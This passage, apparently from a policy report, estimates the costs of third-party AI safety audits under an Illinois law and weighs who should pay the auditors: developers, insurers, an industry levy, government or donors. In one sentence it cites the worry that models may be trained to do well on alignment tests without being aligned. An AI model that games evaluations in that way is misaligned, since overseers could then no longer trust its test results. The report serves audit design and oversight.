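If a developer skipped three audits in a row and each counted as one violation, the fines could reach $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the next two. The $7 million total is almost exactly the low estimate of the company-wide audit's three-year cost and less than a fifth of the high estimate.

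### A smaller firm with one agent

This firm wants an AIUC-1 certificate for one agent built on another company's model. Auditors don't publish prices for that work, so the table uses the US defence department's estimates of what a CMMC assessor charges, which are $31,234 for a small company and $52,056 for a larger one. Amounts in the table are again in thousands of dollars.

| Budget line | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Basis |
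|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | 7–20 | 3–7 | 3–7 | Assumed |
| Access | 13–52 | 7–26 | 7–26 | Assumed |
| First testing | 36–78 | 36–78 | 36–78 | Fee estimated, testing days assumed |
| Retests (three more quarterly rounds) | 14–78 | 14–78 | 14–78 | Hourly rate estimated, days assumed |
| Retention | 3–13 | 3–13 | 3–13 | Assumed |
| **Total without remediation** | **73–241** | **63–202** | **63–202** | |
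| Remediation | 13–130 | 13–52 | 13–52 | Assumed |
| **Total with remediation** | **86–371** | **76–254** | **76–254** | |

The three-year total is $199,000 to $645,000 without remediation and $238,000 to $879,000 with it. These figures are less reliable than the frontier ones because CMMC assessors check network security and don't attack AI agents.

A round of attacks on the agent costs about $4,700 in the low case, which covers one tester for two days and $500 of computing. The high case costs $26,000 and covers two testers for five days and about 3,000 short runs at $1.73 each. Replacing the low-case rounds with high-case ones would raise the low three-year total from $199,000 to about $455,000, so a buyer should ask how many days of testing each quarter includes.

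Other changes would affect the total less. Using ten times as much computing in each round would bring it to about $253,000. Adding a second agent would bring it to about $255,000 if the auditor could reuse the whole review of the firm's controls, which is optimistic. If every fix failed once, the firm would spend another $39,000 on remediation in the low case, but the auditor could check the second attempt in the next quarterly round.

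A firm with $10 million in revenue would spend 0.7 to 2.4 percent of it in the first year, excluding repairs. The frontier developer at the threshold would spend a similar share of its revenue on a company-wide audit, although the smaller firm would get a much narrower one.

### Objections to compulsory audits

Opponents of the Illinois law have focused on the audit. Reed (2026), in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*, quotes Jeremy Kudon, director of the American Innovators Network, a technology advocacy group, who called everything except the third-party audit "defensible" and very close to California's law. Kudon had expected Illinois to follow California so that a national standard could develop. He also complained that the major AI companies are essentially regulating themselves. Reed notes that people in the state have made the same criticism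 of measures pending in Congress.

Companies with less than $500 million in revenue don't need the Illinois audit, so critics who also told Reed that the law raises new barriers for start-ups are mostly wrong about the audit itself. But small firms can face the cost indirectly if large customers start to demand certificates, as large defence contractors have done with CMMC. A future law could also set a lower threshold. Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, accept that a small start-up might decide not to launch a product if it can't afford even a low-level audit. They suggest that regulators with technical knowledge could grant quick exemptions, though those regulators would also need funding.

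Duplicate audits are a reasonable worry for larger developers. In the low case, a second AAL-2 audit with nothing reused would add $1.64 million in the first year, covering the audit fee and the developer's staff and access work. If the second regulator accepted the first auditor's report, the extra cost could be close to zero. Illinois can accept an equivalent federal audit, so the extra cost largely depends on whether Congress and other states write similar requirements.

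Delaying a release could cost a developer more than the audit fee. If a new model would raise the $500 million developer's annual revenue by 10 percent, each week of delay would cost it about $960,000 in sales. The Illinois Act does not require a developer to wait for an audit before releasing a model, so this objection applies more to proposals to require approval before release. In a voluntary audit, the developer can reduce the delay by starting the tests on an earlier version, but the auditor then has to show that the results still apply to the released one.

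The shortage of auditors is harder to answer. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column for accountants, Bramwell (2026) writes that the law requires an audit by "a profession that does not exist". That is a slight overstatement, because METR, Apollo and others already do parts of the work. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that non-profits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating frontier AI safety. They think these organisations could cover the lower assurance levels by drawing on people from related fields, but could not immediately give every developer the highest levels.

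A narrow audit team may also miss problems. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants audit teams to include every role on the development team. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors can't examine a role nobody on their team understands. If he is right, even the high fee of $3 million may be too low. With no profit for the auditor, that fee would pay for about ten evaluators at the $300,000 a year assumed earlier, and a frontier developer has far more than ten kinds of specialist.

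*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* identifies two drawbacks of audits that the budgets leave out: the risk of leaking sensitive information and damage to the developer's reputation. It argues that practices from other industries can reduce both. Reputational damage is a poor reason to avoid an audit if the findings are accurate, but a developer will still weigh it when deciding whether to volunteer for one.

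Other critics worry that the money will buy too little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether a developer's training has just taught its models to do well on alignment tests. These are objections to cheap, superficial audits, and answering them would increase the budget.

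### Why supporters think developers can afford it

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025) puts yearly capital spending at top AI companies at $19 billion to $100 billion each. Even the high first-year audit cost of $14 million is 0.07 percent of the lower figure. This is strong evidence against the claim that audits would cripple the leading companies. The comparison is much less relevant to a developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue and may still be losing money.

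Supporters also expect customers and insurers to want audits. Brundage and colleagues argue that businesses in sensitive fields such as health and defence need a reliable way to check a developer's promises, and that governments should require audits when buying AI. One $20 million contract won with an audit's help would pay for the first year of either case, if the contract is profitable enough. But no published figures appear to show how many contracts developers have won or lost because of an audit.

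The most important argument concerns the harm an audit might prevent. An audit that costs $2.7 million a year would break even if it reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss, the Illinois threshold for catastrophic damage, by 0.27 percentage points. At $14 million a year, it would need to reduce the chance by 1.4 points. The required reductions would be smaller if the calculation included deaths or larger losses. Nobody has measured how much an AI audit reduces the risk, so it is unknown whether audits achieve these reductions.

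Much of the damage would also fall on people who are not the developer's customers. A developer may therefore buy less auditing than is best for society, even if it judges its own interests correctly. This is a reason to require audits by law, but it doesn't settle who should choose and pay the auditor.

### Payment by the audited company

Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. This is easy to administer and puts the cost on the company whose products create the risk. It also gives the auditor a reason to please the client. Koivula and Tlaie point to Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud while auditing Enron's accounts and earning millions in consulting fees from the company.

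The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors (Duflo and colleagues, 2013). For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories reduced their pollution. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) cites the study on auditor independence.

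The experiment changed several things at once, so some of the improvement may have come from the repeated measurements rather than the new way of paying. Smoke is also easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive. Even so, a randomised experiment is much stronger evidence than one accounting firm's failure, and this one suggests that auditors respond to who hires them.

Brundage and colleagues think there is too little evidence to recommend one payment model, but their standards become stricter as assurance rises. At AAL-2 they want auditors to have income from several sources, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company must pay. Under that rule, a developer could not directly pay the $3 million fee in the high case.

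Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture announced a multi-year commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic financially, but the partnership would be hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's rule against other significant business with the developer.

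### Insurers

An insurer that will have to pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to hire a strict auditor, because it wants to know how likely those accidents are. An early example of combining insurance with inspection came after a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Koivula and Tlaie describe this as the beginning of the first TÜV, one of Germany's technical inspection organisations.

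Insurers could also let the developer keep paying for the audit and discount its premium in return. On a $5 million premium, a 20 percent discount would cover the whole low-case fee. Both numbers are invented, because insurers have not published premiums for frontier developers.

Unlike a boiler explosion, a single fault in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day. Koivula and Tlaie think this makes AI risks hard to insure and that insurers would first need clear liability laws. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. An insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to pay anyone to examine it. Insurance is therefore more promising for the firm with one agent than for catastrophic risks at a frontier developer.

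### An industry levy

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Using total capital spending, they calculate that each large company would pay about $10 million to $50 million a year. The amount is plausible, since the mean audit fee in the S&P 500 was $12.2 million and the auditor's fee and credits in the high case come to $7 million a year.

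This arrangement is the closest to the Gujarat experiment. Smaller developers would also pay less, because the levy rises with spending, and one fund could reuse tests at several companies. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating assessors after a set period, which limits dependence but means each new team has to learn the company from scratch.

The companies could still influence a voluntary fund by threatening to leave it. The proposal asks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to provide the initial money. An independent non-profit would run the fund and consult both industry and civil society. A compulsory levy would be safer, but it would need a law. It also wouldn't pay for the developer's own staff or repairs, which make up a large part of the total in both cases.

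### Government

Stein and colleagues compared nine audit regimes in high-risk industries, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and medical software. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the possible harm was severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive, and checking a company's claims was expensive. In aviation, public bodies help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it, while for the security of radio devices they mainly supervise private auditors.

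On that basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests of advanced models. Private firms could do most governance and security audits and black-box tests under public supervision, funded by both the public budget and industry fees. The division is sensible, but the study describes who does audits in other industries and does not measure which arrangement works best.

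Stein and colleagues think public testing in a jurisdiction such as the EU or US might need hundreds of employees. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues, though it does research as well as testing. Governments don't depend on developers for fees, but they may want a national AI industry to succeed, and a new government can cut the testing budget. Taxpayers would also pay for costs that developers create, unless industry fees covered them.

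### Philanthropy

The donations that let METR work without fees can change quickly. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought donations and said that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. METR then raised $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026, which would pay for yearly AAL-2 audits of six developers for almost 12 years at the low fee, if METR spent it on nothing else. Donations could fall just as suddenly, and a yearly legal duty needs steadier funding.

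Donors would also have to replace the free computing that METR gets from developers. Attackers who stole a METR API key used up $600,000 in donated credits over three weeks (Infosecurity Magazine, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*). The same amount would pay two evaluators for a year.

### Independence that money does not buy

Changing who pays would not remove every pressure on evaluators. Chiodo worries that those who work inside a company will make friends there and find it harder to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating staff would help, but it would require more time for access and training.

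The developer may also control what the public sees, whoever pays. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even if a levy or a government grant had funded the assessment, changing the publication terms would have required the developer's agreement or a law.
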